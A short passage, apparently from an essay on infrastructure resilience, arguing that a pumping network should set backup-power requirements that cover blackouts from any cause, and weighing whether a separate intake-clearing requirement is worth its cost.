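The pumping network would make a similar mistake if it required generators only for blackouts caused by storms because a storm caused the last one. A requirement to run for three days without mains power covers blackouts from storms, cyberattacks and failed power stations, but it doesn't cover debris in the pumps' intakes. A separate minimum requirement for clearing the intakes might be worth adding if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents and a test shows that clearing them keeps the pumps running.
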